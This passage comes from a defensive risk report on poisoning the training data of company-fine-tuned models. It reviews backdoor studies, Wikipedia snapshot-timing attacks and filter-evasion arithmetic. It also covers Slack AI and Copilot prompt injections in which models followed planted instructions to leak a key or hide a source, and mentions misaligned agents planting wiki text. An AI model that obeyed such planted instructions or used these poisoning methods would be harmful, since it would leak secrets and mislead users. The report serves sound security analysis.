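| Uploading credentials, Pallakonda and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | Under 750 | About 1,000 in many runs |
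| Running an attacker's program, Hu and colleagues | From scratch, then clean post-training | 250 | About 500,000 for the strongest result |

The experiments also used different models and settings, so the behaviour alone may not explain the gaps. Still, a security team shouldn't treat 250 texts as a general threshold. Fewer could be enough to teach a simple change in fine-tuning, while an agent's action that has to last through post-training could take far more.

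In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu and colleagues ran some tests with fewer documents. With 250, the backdoor never worked at any model size. With 50,000 documents and an odd string of characters as the trigger, it worked 0.6% of the time in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 20.8% in the 1.7-billion model and 0.8% in the 4-billion model. The smallest model had the highest share of poison, 0.07%, but did no better than the largest, which had 0.01%. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share explains these results. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the variation may be chance.

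### What the 92.7% success rate counts

Hu and colleagues' best-known figure, 92.7%, counts a success if any of 32 responses to a prompt contains the attacker's command. The rate for a single response is much lower:

| Model size | Ordinary text as trigger: any of 32 | Single response | Odd string as trigger: any of 32 | Single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
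| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

If each response independently had the same chance $p$ of containing the command, the chance that at least one of 32 responses contained it would be $1-(1-p)^{32}$. For a $p$ of 1.8%, that is 44%, but the measured rate was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated on a small group of prompts.

The any-of-32 rate is a reasonable measure for an agent that meets the trigger many times a week, because the attacker needs only one success. The single-response rate is better for a payment that the agent makes only once. Both rates are averages over three training runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with ordinary text as the trigger, the any-of-32 rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across runs.

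### Are larger models easier to poison?

Attacks succeeded more often on larger models throughout Hu and colleagues' main experiment. Older fine-tuning studies mostly found the same. In Wan and colleagues' tests with 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model had more than twice the error rate of the 770-million-parameter one. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, fine-tuned on datasets with 25 to 100 poisoned examples in 5,000. Larger models learned to give harmful and politically biased answers more readily, but the trend for a backdoor in computer code was not statistically significant. Among Google's Gemma 2 models, however, the larger versions were less affected.

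Souly and colleagues found little difference between model sizes, but their larger models also trained on more clean text. A larger model may learn from fewer examples while the extra clean text slightly weakens the poison, so the two effects could roughly cancel out.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that larger models kept less of the poison after fine-tuning. They studied comments on public web pages, the closest public equivalent to workplace chat, since many people can add short texts to a page that somebody else runs. They trained models from scratch with a small amount of text praising one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Then they checked how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company. With 0.1% poison, the increase over a clean model was:

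| Model size | Before supervised fine-tuning | After it |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Graf and colleagues didn't test why the larger models kept less of the bias. Larger models may learn more from the same examples, so the clean fine-tuning that every model went through may have replaced more of their bias. But if that were the only reason, Hu and colleagues' larger models should have lost more of their backdoor too, and they kept more of it.

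The difference between the two kinds of poison may matter more. A preference for Boeing has no trigger, so it can affect any comparison of the two companies, and fine-tuning on balanced answers could weaken it directly. But clean fine-tuning data would rarely include a backdoor's trigger. The form of the text may also have mattered. Graf and colleagues planted questions with answers, and Hu and colleagues' backdoor was also weak when they planted conversations instead of prose. Even then, the backdoor's effect grew slightly with model size, so the form doesn't explain the whole difference.

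The two experiments used models that barely overlap in size, and most companies fine-tune larger models than either team trained. Until somebody tests both kinds of poison on the same large models, companies have no good reason to rely on a model's size to protect it from poisoning.

### How much clean training removes

Immediately after poisoning, Souly and colleagues' German backdoor in Pythia worked almost every time. Its success then fell slowly over at least 1,700 updates on clean text. How quickly it fell depended on how they had spread the poison, but they compared only three arrangements, too few to find a rule. When they fine-tuned Llama on the poison first and then on 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success fell to nearly zero.

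Clean training worked much faster when it targeted the behaviour. Souly and colleagues took two GPT-3.5-turbo models with the German backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English. A hundred examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples reduced the rate almost to zero. The examples didn't need to contain the trigger, but the team had to know that unwanted German was the problem, so a company that doesn't know what an attacker planted can't choose its examples this way.

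Training that isn't aimed at the backdoor may leave it in place. After Hu and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning on more than 140,000 clean examples, the 4-billion-parameter model's any-of-32 rate was 92.0%. It was 91.3% after training on preferred answers and 92.7% after training on automatically checked command-line tasks. If a company trains on raw wiki pages and then on carefully reviewed pairs, the second stage may weaken some planted behaviours, but the company shouldn't assume that it has removed them.

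### From experiments to wiki pages and chat

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided exactly what text the model would train on. Souly and colleagues note that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but they call the feasibility of such an attack "less well studied". On a wiki, planted text has to get through selection, filtering and often rewriting before it can count towards any threshold.

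Graf and colleagues estimated the losses along the way for web comments:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{extracted}) \times P(\text{passes filters}).$$

Of the sampled pages, 3.4% had comments. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 comments in the dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages.

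That figure is little reassurance to a company, because its engineers choose the wiki spaces and chat channels, and the connector copies nearly everything in them. The example company selected a quarter of its pages, so a page picked at random has a 25% chance of reaching the filters. A contractor who knows which spaces hold the official procedures can probably choose a page with a better chance.

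Rewriting gives more protection, but only against some kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite poisoned web pages in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, an artificial trigger in 6.7%, and favourable claims about a company in 65.3%. If the same rate applied to Souly and colleagues' 250 gibberish documents, about three would remain. Turning a page into question-and-answer pairs may drop more than rewriting does, since a pair covers only part of the page. A supplier's name would probably survive much better than an artificial trigger, because the conversion model needs the name to write a useful question.

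The example company's wiki produces one and a third pairs per page, so planting the 50 to 90 examples that worked on GPT-3.5-turbo would mean changing about 38 to 68 pages, if every resulting pair carried the planted behaviour. That is a lot of pages for one contractor to change without anyone noticing. But a single edit to a contact list that many pages display could reach as many pairs, although many of those pairs would be about something else on the page.

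If a support channel's messages become training pairs without rewriting, a contractor could write 90 answers in a few weeks of ordinary work. But the contractor usually controls only the answers, and a backdoor's trigger has to appear in the question. The trigger would therefore have to be a subject that colleagues already ask about often, such as a particular supplier.

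## Has text that outsiders or junior staff could write already reached models?

In the poisoning experiments, researchers planted the text themselves. Outside the laboratory, strangers' text has reached commercial models through training, and text that any employee could write has reached workplace assistants through search. None of these six cases combines the two, with text planted in an internal wiki or chat changing a fine-tuned model:

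| Case | Who could write the text | How it could reach the model | Did anyone plant it for a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia snapshots | Anyone | Training | No, researchers estimated what was possible |
| DeepSeek R1 | A GitHub user | Training or live search, unresolved | Yes |
| Scam addresses in generated code | Scammers | Training | Unknown |
| Slack AI | Any member of the workspace | Live search | Yes, in a demonstration |
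| Copilot and SharePoint | Any employee who can share a file | Live search | Yes, in an experiment |
| ByteDance | No text involved | Changes to training code, allegedly | No |

### Training or live search

People use "poisoning" both for planting text in training data and for planting text that a model finds through search, which makes reports hard to compare. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes on a false article ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The writer put it on a personal website, and less than 24 hours later leading chatbots were repeating it. Developers don't collect data, train a model and release it in a day, so the chatbots almost certainly found the article by searching the web.

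Text that affects a model's output within hours of being written probably didn't reach the model through training. If the effect appears after six months, the text could have arrived through training or through a search tool, since search tools can find old pages too.

Some assistants also have a memory, a store of notes that they reread in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) observed "numerous real‑world attempts" to plant lasting product recommendations in these memories, using links that fill in a prompt when clicked. These attempts don't change the model's parameters, but they show that people will plant text in assistants for commercial reasons. A company that trains on its assistant's past conversations could carry the recommendations into its next model.

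### Wikipedia's predictable snapshots

Wikipedia snapshots, like those a connector takes, can capture a bad edit before volunteers repair it, even though they often do so within minutes. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calculates how often an attacker could exploit this.

At the time, Wikipedia started copying its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs ran in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in order of ID number, and the whole job took nearly a day. Because the programs worked at a similar speed every time, an article's place in the previous run predicted its place in the next one. If $t_0$ is the start of a run and $t_i$ is the moment when a program copies article $i$, then

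$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}}).$$

Wikipedia published the start times but not when it copied each article, so Carlini and colleagues inferred the copying times from the edits. Wikipedia must have copied each article between the last edit included in the snapshot and the first edit missing from it. That gap was often several days, but each program copied articles in order, so the researchers could narrow it using neighbouring articles. Most of their predictions for the next snapshot were correct to within about 30 minutes.

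They also needed to know how long bad edits last, so they went through 18 months of edit history and picked out repairs by the wording of editors' comments, without vandalising any pages themselves. About 32% of the repairs came more than an hour after the bad edit.

An attacker can fail by editing too late, after the program has copied the article, or too early, so that somebody repairs it first. For an edit made $a$ minutes after the predicted copying time, the share of attempts that succeed is

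$$A(a) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} e_i(a)\,\bigl(1 - r_i(a)\bigr),$$

where $D$ is the set of articles, $e_i$ is 1 if the edit comes before the copy and 0 otherwise, and $r_i$ is the chance of a repair in between. A negative $a$ means editing before the predicted time. The best value of $a$ gave 6.5%.

The 6.5% estimate is much lower than 32% because the calculation used the worst copying time for the attacker in each half of the formula. It also allowed only one attempt per article. But it favoured the attacker by ignoring Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on suspicious addresses, and by choosing $a$ with hindsight. Carlini and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, but they note that the figure is far above the share of data that earlier poisoning attacks needed. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than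 the English one, mostly because smaller editions have more predictable snapshots.

### A scheduled export from a company wiki

The timing problem also affects any export that runs on a regular schedule. Suppose a connector copies a wiki every $T$ hours and colleagues repair a bad edit after $L$ hours. If the edit comes at a random time, the connector captures it with probability $L/T$, or 1 if $L$ is longer than $T$. With a weekly export and a repair after one hour, the probability is about 0.6%. An insider who knows the schedule can make the edit just before the export, so capture is close to certain.

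The 6.5% figure doesn't carry over to company wikis because it depends on Wikipedia's volunteers, who watch for bad edits to pages they have no other reason to read. A company wiki may have nobody doing that. In the example company, the contractor's extension number 4410 had been on page 48151 for 171 days when the connector copied it on 1 September. Every weekly export in that period would have included it, without anyone needing to time the edit. The study's data also included only edits that somebody eventually reverted, so it leaves out plausible wrong numbers that nobody questions.

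This limits the defence Carlini and colleagues proposed, which is to hold each snapshot back and apply any repairs that trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimated that on English Wikipedia, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. At the example company, a one-day wait would catch a page that somebody defaced overnight, but it wouldn't have caught 4410.

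### Did a GitHub repository poison DeepSeek R1?

In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) describe what they consider a real case of poisoned training data. Pliny, a pseudonymous researcher, had published jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) for more than 25 models in a public GitHub repository. A short prompt that referred to this work made DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 drop its restrictions. Figueroa and Pliny say the prompt worked without a live internet connection, and they conclude that R1 had learned the jailbreaks from the repository during training.

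Their article establishes that the prompt worked, but not why. It includes no logs showing that search was off and no comparison with a similar prompt about someone else, and it reports no replication by another team.

Live search could explain the R1 result, but the evidence comes from a different model and doesn't settle the matter. Pliny gave a similar demonstration on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, and in that case said it used the model's search tool to find text planted online months earlier. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* quotes a security researcher, Vitaly Simonovich, who classified the Qwen case as prompt injection. He added that it could become data poisoning if a model trained on the repository.

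R1 may also have been easy to jailbreak regardless of its training data. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, reports that every jailbreak a team tried against DeepSeek's chatbot succeeded. If almost any jailbreak works on a model, the success of one is little evidence of where the model learned it.

Figueroa and Pliny also cite the delay as evidence. In July 2024, a participant in their online discussions predicted that planted text would take about six months to show up in new models, and R1's behaviour fits that prediction. But a search tool could also have found a repository that had been public for six months, so the delay doesn't establish that R1 learned the text in training.

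A fairly simple test could separate these explanations. DeepSeek published R1's parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it on a machine with no internet connection. A tester could then run the original prompt alongside versions that name an invented jailbreaker. If only Pliny's name worked, training would be the likely cause, although R1 might have learned about Pliny from news articles and social media rather than the repository. Until somebody publishes such a test, I'd treat the account as an unconfirmed lead.

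### Scam addresses in generated code

There is much better evidence that outsiders' text from scam websites entered models through training. In November 2024, a user asked ChatGPT for a script to buy cryptocurrency tokens on a trading site called pump.fun. The script sent the private key of the user's wallet to a scam address, and thieves took about $2,500 within 30 minutes. Pump.fun had no official programming interface for trading, and the scammers had written documentation for a fake one and posted it on GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and other sites where the public can post.

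In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was an isolated incident. They found 28,570 working pages from two public lists of scam addresses. From these pages, language models wrote more than 265,000 ordinary programming requests that the pages' content might answer. Four production models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3) wrote code for the requests without using search. Three scam-detection services checked every web address in the code. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address.

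Some of those addresses came from the requests. All four models produced malicious code for 3,150 requests, and 1,991 of these already included a scam address that a model could copy. The 4.24% therefore doesn't reliably measure what the models learned in training.

The team's follow-up test allows a cleaner comparison. It used 1,377 requests on which all four models had failed, after people had checked that each was a normal developer's request. Only 342 named a scam address. Seven models that came out in 2025 gave these results:

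| Model | Malicious code, all requests | Malicious code, requests naming no scam address | Requests blocked by a content filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 13.8% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 35.7% | 8.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 43.7% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 47.0% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 47.3% | 48.8% | 0.9% |

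Leaving out the requests that named an address barely changes the rates, so copying from the request doesn't explain them. The rates are high because Chen and colleagues chose requests on which four models had already failed. The rates therefore don't measure how often a developer would get a scam address in normal work, and newer models have since replaced all seven tested.

A model might also guess some addresses, since a fake project's address may be easy to work out if the request names the project. Guessing seems unlikely to explain all the results, but the experiment can't distinguish a correct guess from a memory.

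Chen and colleagues show contamination, but not that anyone intended it. Scammers write such pages to fool people and search engines, and a page that does this well may end up in training data even if its writer never thought about language models. The pump.fun scammers may have had AI systems in mind too, but the test results can't show that. A company that finds a wrong number on its wiki has the same difficulty, because the number could be a typing error or a fraud, and a model trained on the wiki learns it in either case.

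The study also shows that outsiders don't need a high success rate. Graf and colleagues found that a single web comment has little chance of entering a dataset. But scammers publish on a large scale across many sites, which few contractors could do on a company wiki.

### Slack AI and Copilot

Two demonstrations from 2024 used the kind of access that a junior employee has. In *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, testers at the security company PromptArmor created a public Slack channel with no other members and posted an instruction there. Another user had stored a secret access key in a private channel. When that user asked Slack AI for the key, the software retrieved both messages and gave them to the model together. The model followed the instruction and displayed a link that would send the key to the attacker if the user clicked it.

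The user had never joined the attacker's channel, but Slack AI searched all public channels. Its answer cited only the user's own private message, so the user had no easy way to find the planted one. The attacker's channel had only one member, so an auditor who ignored single-member channels would also have missed the planted message.

PromptArmor told Slack about the problem on 14 August 2024. Five days later Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that letting members search public channels was intended behaviour. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack released a patch the same day. Slack (2024) described the circumstances as "very limited and specific" and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

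*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested Microsoft 365 Copilot on files in SharePoint. In the scenario, a saleswoman shares a false sales report with her director. At first the attack failed because Copilot presented the false and real reports side by side, with links to both, which would have made a careful director suspicious. When the researchers added an instruction to the false report, Copilot used only that report, and a further instruction made it leave out the link.

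A model trained on both reports might not give the director that first warning. It would normally answer with one set of figures and no links, so a false document containing no instructions could do more harm through training than it did through Copilot. RoyChowdhury and colleagues didn't test this, and they distinguish their attack from data poisoning.

Copilot stopped using the false report about 42 seconds after it was deleted. When the false text was removed but the file was kept, Copilot took about 74 seconds to stop using the text. Removal would not have worked this quickly with a fine-tuned model.

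Text that a model retrieves can still end up in training data later. If the director saves Copilot's answer in a new document and a connector copies that document into the dataset, the false figures appear there under the director's name. The saleswoman can delete the original. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe such saved answers as a way for misinformation to spread through a company.

Microsoft's response is less clear than Slack's. Mandy (2024), in an article also titled *ConfusedPilot*, writes that Microsoft took the lead in contacting the researchers, but mentions no fix. Mandy wrote for Symmetry Systems, a security company whose chief executive is one of the researchers. The team says on the *ConfusedPilot* project website that the problem also affects other retrieval systems, and recommends existing Microsoft tools, including Prompt Shields, which looks for instructions hidden in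 documents.

Both demonstrations prove that a low-privilege account can get text into a workplace model's input, but they provide no evidence about what happens when a company trains on that text.

### The ByteDance intern

Junior insiders have other ways to interfere with a model. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed a doctoral intern surnamed Tian in August 2024 and later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company alleges that Tian tampered with a model-training project in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). Insurance Journal (2024) reports that he allegedly did this by manipulating code, and that he did not immediately respond to messages.

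The size of the damage is disputed. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) put it at $10 million in its headline. According to Marketing-Interactive, ByteDance rejected online claims that the disruption involved more than 8,000 graphics processors. ByteDance also says that the tampering affected a research project and not its official products.

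If ByteDance's account is right, Tian, a junior insider, sabotaged model training for about two months over an ordinary workplace grievance. The case makes it easy to believe that an insider could have a motive to attack. It is weaker evidence about wikis, because Tian had access to the training code, which a contractor who can only edit pages lacks.

### Why silence about internal cases proves little

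Several things would have to happen before a poisoned internal wiki was publicly reported. Someone at the company would have to notice the model's bad answer and suspect more than an ordinary mistake. Investigators would then have to trace the answer to a page, which may be impossible without good provenance records. Finally, the company would have to publish an embarrassing account of its own staff and security.

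Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that planted text had changed the models of 100 companies, that 10% of them noticed, that 20% of those traced the cause, and that 10% of those published it. Each case would then have a 0.2% chance of becoming public, and the chance of hearing about none of them would be

$$(1 - 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.1)^{100} \approx 0.82.$$

Someone who initially thought 100 cases and no cases equally likely would still put the probability of 100 cases at 45% after hearing of none. If all three rates were 50%, the absence of reports would almost rule out 100 cases. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how well companies detect and report such attacks.

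ByteDance's behaviour suggests that companies are slow to report such incidents. It dismissed the intern in August but didn't confirm the incident until October, in response to reports already circulating. The intern's sabotage disrupted training jobs, which engineers notice, but a wrong extension number in a fluent answer would attract far less attention.

Carlini and colleagues reported in 2023 that they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. To look for one, they checked public image datasets for websites that had changed both their owner and their pictures since the dataset's release. They found one match in one dataset, a site whose new owner was showing advertisements, and none in another. Outsiders can't run a search like this on a company's wiki, and few companies keep the records to run it themselves.

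## How can the risk from a given source be estimated?

There are no public cases of a poisoned company wiki to count, so a company has to estimate the risk from a source in parts: who might plant text there, how many training examples that text would produce, and how much harm a model trained on them could do.

### Who might plant text

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks from insiders and from misbehaving AI models into means, motive and opportunity. The paper is for companies that build the most advanced models, but the same three factors apply to a wiki. Anyone with an account has the means to write a false page, and the write-access audit measures opportunity, but motive is much harder to measure.

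An aggrieved employee knows which pages colleagues rely on, but has to find time to plant instructions alongside normal work, and the wiki puts their name on every edit. Two publications give figures for insider attacks in general, but neither gives one for poisoned training data. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), part of a yearly study of data breaches, attributes 3% of breaches to people misusing their privileges, down from 7% and 8% in the two previous editions. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) attributes 27% of insider incidents at 354 organisations to malicious insiders, an average of 6.3 such incidents per organisation. But Ponemon studied only organisations that had already had a serious insider incident, so a typical company probably has fewer.

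Malicious insiders seem more inclined to steal from AI projects than to tamper with them. The final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes alleged thefts of code or trade secrets from Tesla, Google and Yahoo (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Of its insider cases, only the one at ByteDance involves sabotage of a model.

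A recruited insider combines an employee's access with an outside group's money and expertise. The group can test text on its own model before the insider posts it on the wiki. Banerjee and Aarne rate nation states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely. These ratings are judgements, and they concern the most advanced models and US national security. Banerjee and Aarne don't count financially motivated criminals among the main threats, because they expect tampering with a model to pay less than ransomware or data theft. That reasoning is weaker for the example company, where a finance assistant that gives out a fraudster's extension number could lead directly to a stolen payment.

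An outsider with a stolen or guest account knows less about the company and could lose access at any time. Stolen accounts are common enough to take seriously. eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that attackers got in by abusing credentials in 13% of breaches. In Ponemon's study, which counts stolen credentials as insider incidents, organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, long enough for a weekly export to run nine times.

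A misaligned AI agent, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could write more pages in a night than a contractor writes in months. Banerjee and Aarne treat such agents as a future threat because they judged that models at the time probably couldn't sabotage the training of their successors. Planting text on a wiki takes much less skill, and any agent with editing rights has the access it needs. Delaney and colleagues expect that, as models improve, it will be harder to argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause harm. To assess whether a model is inclined to misbehave, they suggest using tests in which it appears to have an unmonitored chance to do so, and records of misbehaviour in real use.

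Searches for backdoors also provide some evidence. Reese and colleagues report that tests of models in public repositories found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. But those repositories don't contain companies' private models, and they describe traditional detection methods as obsolete for today's large language models. The likelihood that any of these four attackers will target a particular wiki therefore remains a matter of judgement.

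### From planted texts to training examples

A company can measure much more about what would happen to planted text once somebody had written it. The expected number of planted examples that reach training is

$$E = T \times s \times y \times f,$$

where the factors have these meanings:

| Factor | Meaning | How to measure it | Example company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ | Texts the attacker writes | Count the pages that the busiest accounts of each type edit | 300 |
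| $s$ | Chance that engineers select a given text | Divide selected pages by all pages, separately for each space | 25% |
| $y$ | Examples made from each selected text | Use the provenance record, then read a sample to see how many keep the page's claims | 4/3 |
| $f$ | Chance that an example passes the filter | Send harmless marked texts through the real pipeline | 50% |

Suppose a contractor writes 300 pages over 60 working days, or five a day. Engineers select 75 of them, which yield 100 question-and-answer pairs. Half of the pairs pass the filter, leaving 50 in the training data. If chance affects each page and pair independently, the number of pairs left will fall between about 35 and 65 95% of the time.

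In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, simple backdoors began to work at roughly 20 to 90 examples. Boisvert and colleagues needed 100 for a harmful agent action, and Pallakonda and colleagues needed about 1,000. With 50 examples, the contractor has a realistic chance of planting a simple behaviour but little chance of planting a complicated one.

As few as 50 planted examples can also threaten confidentiality. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied attackers who contributed training examples to make the finished model reveal other contributors' questions. The attackers didn't know the base model or what others had contributed. On a mathematics dataset with about 5,000 clean examples, adding 50 planted ones raised the share of questions the attackers could recover almost word for word from 2.4% to 8.8%. In the main experiment, the attackers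 submitted finished question-and-answer pairs, so the result applies more directly to a support channel than to wiki pages that a model rewrites.

If a pipeline has several filters, engineers should test each one on text that has passed the filters before it. Graf and colleagues did this for web pages with planted comments. Of these pages, 28.8% passed basic rules on length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed language checks, and 47.1% of the pages still left passed a quality filter, so an estimated 5.5% passed all three. If engineers instead tested each filter on the original pages and multiplied the pass rates, they could count the same rejected page several times and underestimate how much poison gets through.

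Pages with natural comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%, so the filters kept out most planted text by rejecting most pages of either kind rather than by singling it out. A company that keeps most of its selected pages won't get this protection, and far more than half of planted examples may pass its filter.

### Which assumptions matter most

Changing one assumption at a time gives:

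| Assumption | Planted examples reaching training |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 |
| The contractor writes 30 pages | 5 |
| The contractor uses a bot to write 3,000 pages | 500 |
| The contractor writes only in selected spaces | 200 |
| Only half of the pairs keep the planted claim | 25 |
| The filter removes nothing | 100 |
| The filter removes 99% of planted examples | 1 |

Doubling any factor doubles the result, so the factors that matter most are those that could be furthest from their assumed values, which here are the number of texts and the filter's pass rate. The engineers already know how many pairs an average page yields, so measuring that more precisely would add little.

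The 25% selection rate is an average over the whole wiki. If engineers take every page in the finance space, the selection rate for pages a contractor writes there is 100%, even if the contractor knows nothing about the dataset.

The same formula gives the number of pages an attacker has to write. In the starting case, the attacker has to write six pages for each planted example that ends up in the training data. Reaching 90 examples would take 540 pages, or 108 working days at the contractor's pace, and reaching 1,000 would take nearly five years. If every page were in a selected space, reaching 1,000 would take 300 working days.

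Planted pages also accumulate. If nobody removes them and the company copies the whole wiki again after 240 working days, the contractor will have 1,200 pages in place and about 200 examples in the next dataset. So $T$ should include everything an account has written that is still in the source, not just its edits since the last snapshot.

The comparison with experimental counts works better for planted behaviours than for single false facts. The model might learn the contractor's false extension, 4410, from only one or two training pairs, because no page gives the correct one.

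### How much more text does a filter force an attacker to write?

If a filter catches a share $c$ of planted text, an attacker has to write $1/(1-c)$ times as much to get the same amount through. A filter that catches 99% multiplies the text required by 100, and one that catches 99.9% multiplies it by 1,000.

Banerjee and Aarne apply this arithmetic to a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens. They assume that the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor average 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens in total. If a filter removes 99.9% of the poisoned text, the attacker needs 287 million tokens, which is 0.00029% of the training text. They conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters can let enough poison through.

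However, Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens for those documents, which makes the total 420,000 tokens without a filter and 420 million with one. This correction makes the attacker's task 46% larger, but 420 million tokens is still a tiny share of 100 trillion, so the conclusion doesn't change for a model of that size.

The same arithmetic is reassuring for a company. The example company's selected pages contain about 21 million tokens, a twentieth of the 420 million the attacker would need. To get 50 examples through a 99% filter, the contractor would have to write 15,000 pages. A 99.9% filter would raise that to 150,000 pages, more than the entire wiki contains.

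Banerjee and Aarne also point out that their calculation assumes the filter never rejects clean text, though real filters do. This problem is also more manageable for a company. People couldn't check 5% of 100 trillion tokens by hand, but if a filter wrongly flagged 5% of the 40,000 pairs, they could check those 2,000 pairs in about 67 hours, at two minutes each.

### Planted texts that pass or fail together

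These calculations treat the filter's decisions on different texts as independent. In practice, one attacker's texts often resemble each other, so the filter may catch or miss them all for the same reason.

In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard quality classifier caught every planted text by marking it as low quality, though the researchers hadn't tried to disguise the texts. Furukawa and Oprea's planted examples looked like ordinary contributions, and even the best filter they tried missed most of them. It scored 0.378 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of poisoned examples a filter catches with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned.

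A pass rate of 50% can therefore describe two very different filters. One might decide on each of the contractor's 100 pairs separately. The other might pass them all or reject them all, with equal probability. The average is 50 in both cases, but the chance of success differs:

| Examples the attack needs | Chance of reaching that number if pairs pass separately | Chance if pairs pass or fail together |
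|---|---|---|
| 40 | About 92% | About 50% |
| 90 | Almost zero | About 42% |

When an attack needs more examples than get through on average, the attacker benefits if texts pass or fail together. A company that used only the average would conclude that the contractor could not get 90 examples through, when the chance is two in five.

A filter that catches 99.9% of planted texts might miss one in every thousand at random, or it might miss every text of one particular kind. An attacker who happens to write that kind doesn't need to write extra texts to make up for the filter. The company should test its filter with several kinds of harmless marked text, such as false contacts, altered commands and unusual recommendations, and record the share of each kind that gets through. For planning, the highest of these shares is safer to use than the average.

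### What the trained model could do

The harm depends on how the company uses the model. If an assistant suggests a wrong extension number to an experienced payroll manager, she may notice. A new clerk probably won't, and a customer usually has no way to check. So the company needs to know how many people use the model, whether they could recognise a bad answer, and whether they would have time to check it.

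The potential harm grows when the model can act through tools. Reese and colleagues note that an attacker who compromises an agent can try to make it take a harmful action, such as running unauthorised code, whereas an ordinary chatbot would only produce harmful text. Delaney and colleagues list questions to ask about such a model: whether it can run commands or change code, what permissions it has, how much of its code is used without human review, and whether it can increase its own access. Their questions are about AI developers' own models, but a company can ask them about any assistant it fine-tunes.

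Planted text can also expose confidential information. In Furukawa and Oprea's attack, the people who planted text later questioned the model to recover what others had written. If the contractor can use the finished assistant, the possible loss includes private material from parts of the wiki that the contractor can't open. Restricting who may use the model would reduce this risk.

### Ranking the sources

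Rough probabilities and estimates of harm in money work better than scores from 1 to 5, even if they are accurate only to the nearest power of ten. Many risk tables multiply a likelihood score by a harm score, but the result has little meaning because a 4 isn't necessarily twice as likely or twice as harmful as a 2.

The table below applies this estimate to the example company. The engineers selected every page in these spaces, so $s$ is 1, and each planted page leads to two-thirds of a training example on average. The page counts, probabilities and losses are invented.

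| Source | Pages one writer could plant | Examples reaching training | Chance of harm in a year | What the model does | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering guides | 300 | 200 | 1 in 100 | Runs commands on servers | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Finance procedures | 30 | 20 | 1 in 100 | Tells staff whom to call about payments | $1 million | $10,000 |
| Support answers | 150 | 100 | 1 in 10 | Answers customers | $100,000 | $10,000 |
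| Client projects | 30 | 20 | 1 in 100 | Drafts documents that a project lead checks | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Company policies | 15 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | Answers staff questions | $100,000 | $100 |

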